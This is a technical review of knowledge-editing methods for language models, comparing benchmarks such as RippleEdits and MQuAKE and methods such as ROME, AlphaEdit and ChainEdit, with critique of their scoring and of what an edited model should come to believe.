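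The edits come in three groups. The first has 2,000 recent facts that were added or changed in Wikidata during a 250-day period after July 2022. The other two have 1,000 false edits each, one about randomly chosen entities and the other about popular ones, whose Wikipedia pages had been among the most viewed. To make a false edit, the program replaces the true object with another that occurs with the same relation, so London might become the capital of France. The paper's text gives a total of 5,000 edits, but its table of statistics lists only 4,000. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average. The researchers read 200 of the questions and found that all made sense and nearly all were grammatical.

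RippleEdits scores an edit only if the model gives the new object when asked directly, and it includes a question only if the model answered it correctly before the edit. This makes a wrong answer more informative, because the model can't have failed simply because it never knew the subject. But it also means that each combination of model and editing method is tested on its own set of questions. For popular edits, about 87% of the questions were kept for LLaMA-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, and 71% for GPT-2 XL. For recent facts, the shares were 44% and 29%.

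### One sentence in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which all change the model's weights. Their baseline was in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Each question follows a sentence such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince". An answer counts as correct if an accepted name for the right object appears in the next 20 tokens the model generates.

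The baseline won easily. These are the scores on popular entities, in per cent:

| Criterion | ROME, LLaMA-7B | In-context, LLaMA-7B | In-context, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 22.0 | 57.2 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
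| Average | 49.4 | 81.3 | 77.7 |

ROME's average of 49.4 overstates its success. Two of the six scores are perfect for reasons that have little to do with consequences. Aliasing tests the edited fact again under another name for the subject, and the filter has already removed every edit that the model failed to repeat. Preservation has very few questions, about one for every two popular edits, and the model passes by naming any one of the remaining objects. The scoring method also raises the average. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) reports that the benchmark's exact-match score searches the question together with the answer, so a question that happens to contain a valid answer counts as correct whatever the model writes.

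A method with these two perfect scores would average 33.3 even if it got everything else wrong. On the other four criteria alone, ROME averages 24 and in-context editing 72. Preservation was harder for ROME on the randomly chosen entities, where it scored 17.8 with the same model.

LLaMA-7B can often work out what follows from Prince having a new brother when the prompt states the fact, so its poor results after ROME can't be due only to weak reasoning. ROME stores the fact in a way that lets the model answer a direct question correctly but makes the fact much harder to use as a premise. By the working definition of belief used here, a model in that state doesn't quite believe that Carminowe is Prince's brother, although it gives that answer when asked.

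In-context editing doesn't show whether a model believes the new fact either, because the answers may be role-play and the fact is gone once the prompt is removed. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) points out that a more elaborate version of the technique requires keeping a store of updates and finding the relevant ones for each question. The paper also attributes that version's lower score on unrelated facts to interference from the material in the prompt.

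### How the edits failed

An edit fails most obviously when the model still gives the old answer. To see how often this happens, Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several combinations of model and editing method into three types. In "no effect" failures, the model gives the old answer. In abstentions, it writes something like "unknown" or "a mystery". In noise failures, it names a wrong object or produces unrelated text.

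For ROME on LLaMA-7B, 20.5% of the failures were of the no-effect type, 45% were abstentions and 34.5% were noise. With in-context editing, the shares were 11%, 71% and 18%. Most failed edits had therefore disturbed the old knowledge without replacing it with the right consequence.

I would not treat these failures as equally bad, but the benchmark does.

 

Someone asked to imagine that Prince had a different mother might reasonably decline to name his aunts, but unrelated text is useless. Abstention may also explain why GPT-3 scores well below LLaMA-7B on logical generalisation in the table, even though it is much larger. In a sample of 100 such questions, GPT-3 abstained on 49% and LLaMA on 28%.

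Logical generalisation was harder for popular entities. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that severity is the reason, since more facts depend on a popular entity. Another possible reason is that the training text states many of those facts directly. The methods also had different weaknesses. On GPT-2 XL, MEND did better than ROME on logical generalisation (39.1% against 26.5%) but much worse on both kinds of compositionality.

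### Newer methods and incomparable scores

AlphaEdit, which protects a sample of old facts while it changes the weights, has not solved the problem. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested it on 100 popular edits. It scored 100% on aliasing and preservation, 59.7% on relation specificity, 48.2% on compositionality I, 21.0% on logical generalisation and zero on compositionality II.

That zero is striking because the right answer to such a question is always the new object, so the model only has to produce "Carminowe" again. A likely explanation is that these methods attach the edit to the tokens of the subject's name, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name. The model has to identify him internally, and by then it may have passed the layers that hold the edit.

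Other recent papers give AlphaEdit different scores. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report 60.5% on logical generalisation for Llama 3 8B, nearly three times the figure in *SUIT*, but only 62.6% on aliasing and 41.4% on preservation. They used 839 popular edits and counted all of them, including failures. They also gave every method a set of neighbouring facts to edit along with the main one. Receiving some of the consequences as further edits makes the logical generalisation test easier, while counting failed edits makes the aliasing test harder.

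Scores from two papers may not be comparable even if both apply the original filter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* warns of this and gives an example. Plain MEMIT succeeded on 18 of 100 popular edits to LLaDA, one of the models that fill in blanks, and scored 33% on logical generalisation. An improved version succeeded on 58 edits but scored 14%. On the few facts that both versions had edited successfully, both scored 33%. The improved version scored lower overall because its additional successful edits were harder ones, which were then included in its test.

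The way round this is to give every method the same questions. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, did so for 100 edits, with these overall scores in per cent:

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.4 | 15.2 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| New fact in the prompt | 39.6 | 43.8 |

On Qwen2.5, ROME did no better than leaving the model unedited. The experiment is small, but it supports the original ranking without depending on the filter.

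Liu and colleagues also used a common set of questions, and found another way scores can mislead. For 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the edit, so a model can get them right by copying. They trained a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on each new fact. Its score rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on questions about consequences that allowed copying, but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on those that didn't. Putting the fact in the prompt raised the second score to 22.4%. Even that is low, partly because many questions concern obscure entities. For example, a model that has learned that Keir Starmer is prime minister still can't name the prime minister's siblings if it doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are.

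No RippleEdits results appear to have been published for the leading models of 2026. Outsiders can't edit the weights of closed models, but they could test in-context editing on them. The nearest evidence comes from related tests on older models. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), which includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, reports that edits usually succeed but that accuracy on multi-step questions is much lower. The gap was larger in smaller models. Current models reason far better than any of these, so they would probably infer more from a fact in the prompt, but it is not known whether they would infer more from a fact written into their weights.

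### Longer chains: MQuAKE

Questions in RippleEdits span at most two hops. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds questions from Wikidata chains of two, three or four facts. One chain runs from the film WALL-E to its creator, Andrew Stanton, then to his employer, Pixar, and its headquarters in Emeryville. Suppose one edit makes James Watt the film's creator and another moves the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The employer of WALL-E's creator should then be headquartered in Beijing.

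Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the original questions correctly. After ROME's edits, it answered only 7.4% of the new ones correctly, even though a correct answer to any of three wordings was enough. Yet in 84.6% of cases, the edited model could recall every link in the chain when asked about each separately. Prompting it to write out its reasoning raised the score to 19.9%, so having to combine the facts silently caused some of the failures, but most remained.

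MQuAKE is limited too, because its questions all ask for the answer after an edit and so don't test whether a method leaves an edit out when it should. Singh checked 1,689 questions of this kind from MQuAKE, CounterFact and a third dataset, and found none that could be answered correctly only by ignoring the edit and using the model's original knowledge. A method that applied its edits far too widely could therefore go undetected on such questions. CounterFact's separate prompts about neighbouring subjects can detect the problem, as can RippleEdits' questions on relation specificity, which ask about the edited subject but have answers that the edit doesn't change.

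### What the graph leaves out

A benchmark can only test consequences that its graph contains. If Wikidata doesn't record Carminowe's profession, the program can't generate a question about it. If Wikidata lists only some of Prince's siblings, a model that correctly names another may be marked wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata may be incomplete or out of date, and suggest that the model's own knowledge could serve as the graph instead.

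RippleEdits only tests facts within two hops of an edit, so it also misses damage further away. For example, an edit to the capital of France shouldn't change the population of Poland, but RippleEdits doesn't check this. Checking such facts systematically would be hard, because someone would have to decide which of countless distant facts should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can distort facts in other domains and that current evaluations largely fail to measure this.

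In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how far edits spread through a hierarchical graph generated by GPT-4o, with broad concepts at the root and specific facts at the leaves. For example, the definition of the DNA double helix is at the root, and the year of its discovery is at a leaf. They applied AlphaEdit and a method for unlearning facts to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while the effects of unlearning tended not to spread far enough. Edited models also contradicted themselves more often, for example by giving Paris as the capital of Germany in one context and of France in another.

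These findings need some caution. According to the paper's summary, over-spreading is worst at the higher levels of the graph, but according to its results section, it is worst at the lower ones. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. In one comparison, on Llama 3 8B, editing with ten training examples scored exactly 25%, and unlearning scored lower, at 16.7%. Some of the reported differences may therefore reflect differences in guessing rather than in knowledge.

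Hand-written rules also suit only consequences that are certain, and a more complete graph wouldn't change that. If Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, a rule can give his new league, because he plays in whichever league the club does. He has probably also moved to the United States, but a test with one right answer can't represent a consequence that is only probable.

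## Letting graph rules choose the follow-up edits: ChainEdit

If an edited model doesn't work out what follows from a new fact, a program can use a graph's rules to derive the consequences and write them into the model as further edits. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It needs a set of rules, a way to apply them to a particular edit, and an editing method such as MEMIT that can write several facts at once.

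### Where the rules come from

ChainEdit mines its rules from Wikidata, whereas Cohen and colleagues wrote the rules for RippleEdits by hand. For each relation, a program samples 10,000 triples and looks for other paths between the same two entities. For example, many people are nationals of the country where they were born, so the program finds a path from person to birthplace to country and generates a candidate rule that infers nationality from birthplace. It searches for two- and three-step paths and for inverse relations, and keeps those that occur often enough. This produced 3,120 candidate rules.

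A frequent path is not always a sound rule, so Dong and colleagues also use a language model to judge the candidates. The program turns each candidate into an if-then sentence, such as "if B is A's father, then B's spouse is A's mother." The model first writes the rule it would apply itself, then rates the candidate as true, usually true, sometimes true, false or uncertain. The program keeps only candidates rated true or usually true. This is meant to select rules that fit the way the model already reasons.

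This filter matters less than ChainEdit's design suggests. Dong and colleagues tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, comparing about 180 of the most frequent rules with a similar number that had passed the model's check. They measured logical generalisation, the RippleEdits score for consequences that follow by rule. With the checked rules, the score rose from 53.0% to 60.0% for one editing method, but by less than two percentage points for each of the other three. Selecting the rules further by hand had no consistent effect.

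### Alice gets a new father

Before use, each rule becomes one or more templates, which pair a relation that triggers the rule with a new fact to generate. The rule about mothers gives two:

- If an edit makes O the father of S, then O's spouse becomes the mother of S.
- If an edit makes O the spouse of S, then O becomes the mother of anyone whose father is S.

In the paper's example, Alice's mother is Rose, and the edit makes Carol her father. ChainEdit proceeds as follows:

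1. The relation "father" triggers the first template, which gives (Alice, mother, Carol's spouse).
2. The program asks the model to complete "The spouse of Carol is", and the model answers "Mary".
3. The program adds (Alice, mother, Mary) to the original edit.
4. An existing editing method writes both facts into the weights.

The example also shows how such a rule can go wrong. If the edit only corrects a mistaken record of Alice's father, Rose is most likely still her mother. If Carol later marries someone else, the second template will record the new spouse as Alice's mother. The nationality rule has many exceptions too. Dong and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to rules, but the current method treats a rule that is usually true as always true.

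Step 2 depends on the model correctly naming Carol's spouse. If it can't, it may produce a wrong name, which step 4 then writes into the weights. The program also can't mine rules from links that are missing from Wikidata. The templates don't delete facts, so they can make Alice a child of Carol but can't remove her from her previous father's children.

Some rules allow more than one update. If an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, the follow-up edit could change Alice's father to Carol's or Carol's father to Alice's. ChainEdit stores both updates as templates so that a user or another program can choose between them. Applying both would swap the fathers, so the siblings would still have different ones.

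### The reported gains

Dong and colleagues tested ChainEdit on the popular-entity edits from RippleEdits, undoing each edit before making the next. They combined it with four editing methods: MEMIT; MEMIT-Merge, a variant from the same group; fine-tuning; and LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. These are the scores for logical generalisation, in per cent:

| Editing method | Llama 3 8B, alone | Llama 3 8B, with ChainEdit | Qwen2.5 1.5B, alone | Qwen2.5 1.5B, with ChainEdit |
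|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 18.6 | 58.7 | 22.1 | 55.8 |
| MEMIT-Merge | 19.3 | 61.5 | 22.3 | 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.2 | 65.5 | 16.5 | 55.6 |
| LoRA | 23.7 | 65.7 | 17.6 | 59.6 |

With MEMIT, the follow-up edits interfered with the original edit, and the share of requested edits that succeeded on Llama fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. MEMIT's key depends on the subject, so Alice's father and Alice's mother have the same key but need different values. The best fit to two values for one key is their average, which may produce neither name. With MEMIT-Merge, which addresses this conflict, 98.2% of the requested edits succeeded.

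ChainEdit's effect on facts that should stay the same is harder to judge. In the main results for fine-tuning on Llama, relation specificity rises from 39.8% to 60.2% with ChainEdit, which would be surprising because ChainEdit makes more edits. But the scores for fine-tuning alone are almost identical to those for MEMIT-Merge alone on every measure, which looks like a mistake in the table. In three other versions of the test, fine-tuning alone scored about 70%, and adding ChainEdit lowered this to between 47.5% and 58.9%, so the extra edits probably did considerable damage there.

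### A test of facts already written

Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations used in RippleEdits, which bases its logical generalisation questions on rules about those same relations. Where the two sets of rules coincide, ChainEdit has already written the answer into the model's weights. A question about Alice's mother then tests whether the model can repeat a second edit rather than infer the answer from the first.

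The other scores fit this reading. On two-step questions, which mostly require the model to combine the edit with another fact, MEMIT on Llama improved only from 34.3% to 37.4%. A stricter test would withhold some of the rules from the method and then ask about their consequences.

Huang and colleagues, whose own method reuses ChainEdit's rules, argue that a method can share types of relation with a benchmark as long as it uses none of the benchmark's questions or answers. That condition rules out leaked answers, but a model that repeats a fact edited into it is still recalling that fact rather than inferring it. They also point out that two changes to the weights can produce the same answers for every fact in an edited neighbourhood but different answers for a fact outside it, so success within the neighbourhood doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

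Their results also cast doubt on the size of the gain. With a MEMIT-style update, Llama 3 8B scored 58.5% on logical generalisation after the requested edit alone and 61.2% after they added the facts derived by rule. That is a gain of 2.7 points, whereas Dong and colleagues report 40. The editing setups differ, but this doesn't obviously explain why the score with the requested edit alone is 58.5% in one paper and 18.6% in the other.

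ChainEdit's baselines show more securely that a model often fails to use an edited fact as a premise even when it has everything else it needs. Dong and colleagues removed the questions that relied on facts the model didn't know, and MEMIT-Merge alone still scored only 19.5% on Llama. When they instead stated the missing facts in the prompt, it scored 33.1%. Writing the consequences into the model may be good enough for someone who only wants correct answers, but it doesn't fix this failure to reason from the edited fact.

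### Putting the graph into a single edit

An earlier method used a graph without making any follow-up edits. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing*, changed how ROME computes the value $v_*$ that it stores for the edited subject. If an edit moves the musician Spike Hughes's origins from London to Philadelphia, their method, GLAME, looks up Philadelphia in a graph and samples the facts around it, such as that the city is known for cheesesteaks. It represents each entity and relation by the model's own early-layer activations. A small neural network then repeatedly mixes each entity's vector with those of its neighbours, which yields a vector $z$ for Hughes that carries information from the surrounding graph. The stored value is

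$$v_* = v + z,$$

where $v$ is the MLP's output for Hughes before the edit. One ROME update then writes $v_*$ into the weights.

GLAME scored slightly higher than ROME on GPT-J (33.0% against 29.7%) on questions that require a further step, such as which food Hughes's home city is famous for. A version that ignored the links between entities reached 30.5%, so only part of the gain came from the graph's structure. The gain may be small partly because the training objective rewards the network for making the model say "Philadelphia" but not for making it say "cheesesteaks".

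Zhang and colleagues also tried writing the sampled facts into GPT-J as separate ROME edits. The score on these questions fell to 13.7%, and the share of successful main edits fell from 100% to 68.9%. Adding facts made the model worse, the opposite of ChainEdit's result. The choice of facts probably explains some of the difference, because GLAME samples whatever lies near the new object, while ChainEdit adds only what a rule derives. ROME also performs poorly with repeated edits.

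### Why neighbouring edits collide

Huang and colleagues applied five editing methods to GPT-J, changing only the requested fact each time, and then tested the neighbouring facts. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

They identify two sources of trouble. The first is that facts that should change together often have similar keys but need different values. If the edited matrix $\hat{W}$ maps $k_1$ to $v_1$ and $k_2$ to $v_2$, then

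$$\hat{W}(k_1-k_2) = v_1-v_2.$$

If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 2 apart, the matrix has to stretch the difference twentyfold, which can badly disturb other keys that share that direction. Edits also leaked into facts that should have stayed the same, and the leakage was worse when those facts' keys were close to the edited key or tightly clustered. These patterns are correlations across naturally occurring edits, so they don't establish the cause.

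The proposed remedy, joint neighbourhood optimisation, chooses all the new values together before it changes any weights. For facts $i$ with keys $k_i$, values $v_i$ and intended answers $o_i$, it minimises

$$\sum_i -\log \mathbb{P}(o_i \mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2.$$

The first term favours values that produce the right answers. The second penalises large changes, more heavily when a key resembles that of a fact to preserve, and $d_i$ measures this resemblance. The third draws values together when their keys are close, since $s_{ij}$ grows as the distance between two keys shrinks. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. If the planned values still leave the main answer, or more than one neighbouring answer, too improbable, the method skips the edit.

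To separate the effect of this planning from that of the extra facts, Huang and colleagues ran three versions with the same MEMIT-style update on Llama 3 8B. The scores are in per cent:

| Version | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Requested edit only | 58.5 | 43.8 |
| Neighbouring facts simply added | 61.6 | 46.5 |
| Same facts, planned jointly | 69.7 | 69.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the planning. With an AlphaEdit-style update, the scores rose a little further, to 72.1% and 72.4%.

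The method skipped 31 of the 839 requested edits. When Huang and colleagues forced it to make every edit, logical generalisation fell from 72.1% to 66.4%, even though skipped edits count against the method on this measure. They made the edits in sequence, so a few bad edits probably spoiled the results of others.

### How far to follow the rules

ChainEdit, as Dong and colleagues describe it, applies its rules only to the requested edit, whereas a reasoner would also apply them to the conclusions. Doing so would quickly require many more edits. If every fact triggered five others, three rounds would turn one edit into 156. Dong and colleagues warn that the number could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands.

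ChainEdit works less well in large batches. With MEMIT-Merge editing Qwen2.5 in batches of 100 requests, 91.5% of the requested edits succeeded with ChainEdit and 97.8% without it. Logical generalisation with ChainEdit was 52.1%, down from 61.0% in batches of two.

Huang and colleagues tried adding facts derived in two steps. Logical generalisation rose by only 0.6 points, while the time per edit went from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds and slightly fewer requested edits succeeded. Replacing 30% of the neighbours with wrong ones, taken from other edits, did more harm, lowering logical generalisation from 72.1% to 64.8% and relation specificity from 72.4% to 63.9%. A language model used to check a sample of the original neighbours classified about 95% as valid, though it may make some of the same errors as the model that helped to generate them.

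### Keeping the edits outside the model

Another way to avoid this damage is to store the edits outside the weights and look them up when a question arrives. These methods change the system's answers but leave the old fact in the model's weights, so the model can still give the old answer if someone queries it without the store.

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a small graph around each edit. The system takes nearby facts from an external graph, adds related ones from the model, and prompts a language model to write a rule for updating them. In the paper's example, the graph gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and an edit changes this to Hawaii. The generated rule also changes his nationality and citizenship to American and discards facts that the current question doesn't need. As with ChainEdit, inferring nationality from birthplace works in this case but would fail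 in many others, though a bad rule in EchoEdit doesn't alter any weights.

A planner, trained to imitate a larger model, splits the question into steps. The system answers each step twice, once from the graph and once from the model with the edited fact in its prompt. If the answers differ, a separate component chooses between them, and if neither is usable, the planner rewrites the step.

On MQuAKE's questions about false edits, EchoEdit scored 68.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. The best earlier method with external edits scored 58.2%, and AlphaEdit 7.4%. Without its graph, EchoEdit fell to 32.8%, and without the generated rules to 51.3%. But on questions about real changes over time, an earlier method scored slightly higher with Qwen2.5 7B.

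When a model answers a question in steps, one early mistake can spoil every later step. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the home country of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model names Mozart, the opera's composer, whom the example treats as its author, but the search through stored edits returns an irrelevant edit about the author of *The Little Prince*. If the system mistakes this for a correction, it replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry and answers "France".

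The system explores several lines of reasoning at once. At each stage, it generates three possible next questions from each line and continues with the two most promising overall. A small separate model compares each answer with the retrieved edit, and the original answer is kept only if the model classifies the two as probably unrelated. This model was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Llama 3 8B in the same role. Replacing it with Llama lowered the system's score on MQuAKE from 53.1% to 38.1%.

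Because the method doesn't change the model's weights, it also works with closed models. It scored 60.8% with GPT-4o, two points above the best competitor, but scored slightly lower than that competitor with GPT-4o mini. On a single processor, it took two to three times as long per question as methods that follow one line of reasoning.

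## Editing models trained on a fully known world

In tests on pretrained models, such as the two-hop questions in RippleEdits, nobody knows exactly what the model read about a fact during training or how much its other answers should change after an edit. Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by inventing a small world, generating text about it and training a model only on that text. One group did this to compare an edited model with an ideal reasoner that had read the same text. Another did it to see how an edit changes the way a model represents the world internally.

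### How an ideal reasoner changes its mind

New information can contradict what a reasoner already believes, as it would if Rome, the capital of Italy, moved to France. The classical theory of how beliefs should then change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a state of belief as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes its three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence. Revision, which the Rome example requires, adds a sentence while removing others.

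Under AGM, a reasoner should give up the beliefs that explain and inform the least, but philosophers have no agreed way to measure this. AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, while Bayesian theories give each belief a probability and adjust it as evidence comes in. The usual argument for Bayesian theories is that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The drawback is that a Bayesian needs a prior, a set of probabilities to start from.

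### A corpus with a known right answer

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, judge edited language models against a Bayesian reasoner. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, covering ten relations, and made five of the relations depend on the other five. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied, so attending a certain architecture school makes someone likely, but not certain, to be an architect. Similarly, citizenship depends on place of birth. The researchers paired relations by how often they occur together, so some pairs are odd, such as an entity's sport predicting its time zone.

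A program then generated sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Each fact appears in ten of these sentences. At least six give the true object, and the rest may be wrong. Other sentences label a claim as true or false, or combine claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus contains 204 million tokens. After about five training passes over it, a model with 83 million weights recalled more than 90% of the facts.

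The Bayesian reasoner learns from the same corpus, mostly by counting. It gives every possible object a starting count of one, adds the number of sentences that name the object, and divides by the total. Suppose Arthur Green could have attended any of three schools, and the corpus names them 8, 1 and 0 times. The probabilities are

$$\frac{8+1}{12} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{1+1}{12} \approx 0.17, \qquad \frac{0+1}{12} \approx 0.08.$$

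An edit counts as a batch of n new sentences that all say the same thing. To make the third school 95% probable, n must satisfy

$$\frac{1+n}{12+n} \ge 0.95,$$

which takes 208 sentences. In general, if the counts add up to N before the edit, a school that the corpus never mentions for Green needs 19N − 20 new sentences. Every earlier sentence about his education therefore adds 19 to the evidence needed to overturn it. In the reported experiments, each edit has the smallest weight that brings the new claim to at least 0.95.

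For a dependent fact, the reasoner averages over the possible schools:

$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school}).$$

If 80% of the first school's graduates are architects, compared with 10% at each of the other two, the probability that Green is an architect is 0.625 before the edit and about 0.13 after it. A good edit to his education should lower the language model's probability for "architect" by about as much.

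### The edit succeeds and goes no further

Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA, restricted to rank-one changes in the MLPs' second matrices and trained for 40 gradient steps per edit. They chose LoRA because other researchers had found it competitive with ROME, and they consider the two methods extremely similar in this setting. But ROME calculates its change from a key and a sample of other keys, whereas LoRA learns its change through gradient steps, so the results apply to ROME only by analogy.

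Edits are most informative when they change the Bayesian reasoner's answer to a dependent question. In the table, accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the reasoner's, and error is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the reasoner's.

| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
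| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same relation, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation, another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The fall from 0.97 to 0.01 probably happened because the model kept giving its old answer, not because the edit destroyed anything. The old answer matched the reasoner's before the edit but not afterwards. In one case, the edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new place of education, San Salvador University. Her most probable occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not change it.

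The Bayesian reasoner is an odd standard here, though. To work out Coates's occupation, it pools the evidence about everyone who attended each school and gives no special weight to what the corpus says about her own job. A human reader who had seen several sentences calling her a producer would probably keep believing them and conclude that she had taken an unusual path. A Bayesian model in which each person has a lasting occupation might well give the same answer. Hase and colleagues accept that other Bayesian models are possible. Their result clearly shows that the edit did not spread along the dependencies in the corpus, but it is weaker evidence that keeping the old answer was irrational.

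The logical tests are harder to interpret because the model failed them before any edit. The probabilities it gave to a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. The probability it gave to an object as the next word also differed by 0.38 from the probability it gave to the completed sentence being true. Editing widened this second gap to 0.53. The edited model could therefore name San Salvador University as Coates's place of education without accepting that statement as true, which would not count as belief under this report's working definition.

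Errors for "and" and "or" were also large, at 0.34 and 0.22, and editing did not change them. Those two tests are imperfect because they multiply the probabilities of two sentences, which is valid only when the sentences are independent. A model that has never learned what "not" means can't apply it to a new fact, so these scores are a poor measure of editing. Hase and colleagues suggest that a larger model might do better.

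### What should follow from an edit?

The testbed has exact answers because its makers decided which facts depend on which others. Nobody can decide this for a model trained on the internet, and Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems that result from this difficulty or make it worse. Some concern what an edit should do, others how to test it, and others whether language models have editable beliefs.

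One problem is background beliefs, which Hase and colleagues illustrate with an old puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to support the claim about ravens, which sounds absurd. How much the apple counts depends on what one already believes about the number of objects in the world. It would settle the question if it were the last unseen object, but would count for almost nothing if billions of others remained unseen. An edited model may likewise reach a surprising conclusion because of something else it believes, and a test that marks this as a failed edit would be wrong. Hase and colleagues suggest first questioning or probing the model about relevant background beliefs. That seems feasible for the obvious ones, but someone has to guess which others are relevant.

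A new fact can also be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to our own, but it is often unclear which world that is. Evaluators can instead test only what holds in all the candidate worlds, in this case that Obama and Trudeau have the same nationality. This test would catch a model that gave them different nationalities, but not one that made both men Peruvian. It helps less with drastic edits, such as one saying that the moon is made of cheese, because no one can list their consequences. Developers might still want to try such edits to find out whether they can change a model's most central beliefs.

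I think missing context is the most practical of these problems. "The Space Needle is in London" might report a move, correct a mistake or set the scene for a story. The tower once stood in Seattle if the sentence reports a move, but not if it corrects a mistake. The sentence also comes without a source. A model should accept a correction from its developers but may do better to doubt the same sentence from a stranger, and editing benchmarks don't distinguish the two. The natural solution is to supply the context. The testbed supplies some of it by attaching a weight of evidence to each edit, but only the Bayesian reasoner receives that weight. The editing method just raises the probability of the new object.

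The most basic doubt is whether a language model has a single set of beliefs. Its training text comes from many authors who disagree, and on one view the model only simulates them, so any beliefs belong to whichever author it is imitating. An edit might then change one imitated author and leave the others alone. Hase and colleagues reply that further training towards truthful answers pushes a model towards a single view of the world, though no one knows how far. Researchers can test this at least partly by checking whether an edit holds when the model writes in different voices. If it doesn't, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training text. A related view treats the model as a database whose developers are responsible for keeping its facts consistent.

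Even a model with a single set of beliefs may never have learned to revise them. It trains on fixed text and fixed ratings, and neither requires it to integrate new information with what it already believes. Editing the model with a few more steps of the same training may not produce that ability. However, Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more during finetuning from sources that have proved informative, which suggests at least a rudimentary ability to revise beliefs rationally.

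It is also unclear whether an edit should express a degree of belief through the model's output probabilities or through the confidence it states. A model can give 80% probability to the title of Beyoncé's latest album, or 100% probability to a sentence that names the album and adds "I am 80% sure of it". Raising the title's probability to 95% may not change the confidence the model states.

The remaining problems mostly concern building tests. Even experts may disagree about the right answer, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous. Some test sentences are too vague to be true or false, such as one from an existing dataset that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. Comparisons of editing methods rarely account for how much computation each method uses, although an agent that spent all its computation on keeping its beliefs consistent could do nothing else.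 Nearly all benchmarks test replacing truths with falsehoods, while most users want to fix errors. The testbed did include some facts that the model had failed to learn. Edits raised the model's accuracy on these from 0 to 1.00, while its accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 1.00 to 0.97.

### Breaking a ring

Hase and colleagues looked only at the edited model's outputs. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, also looked at the model's activations, using an even simpler world. Its 2,048 entities are numbers, and each of three rings arranges all of them in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, which lead from each entity to the one that is one, two, three or four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The training text consists of random walks, which list an entity, one or two relations, the entity they lead to, and so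 on.

In a ring of entities, if B is one step clockwise from A, then A is one step anticlockwise from B. To test whether a small two-layer model had learned this, Nishi and colleagues left some facts out of the training text but kept the reverse of each. The model got 94% to 99% of the omitted facts right, depending on the ring, about the same as for facts it had seen. It scored between 79% and 94% on combinations of two relations that it had not seen together. When the researchers projected its activations into three dimensions, the entities formed a ring.

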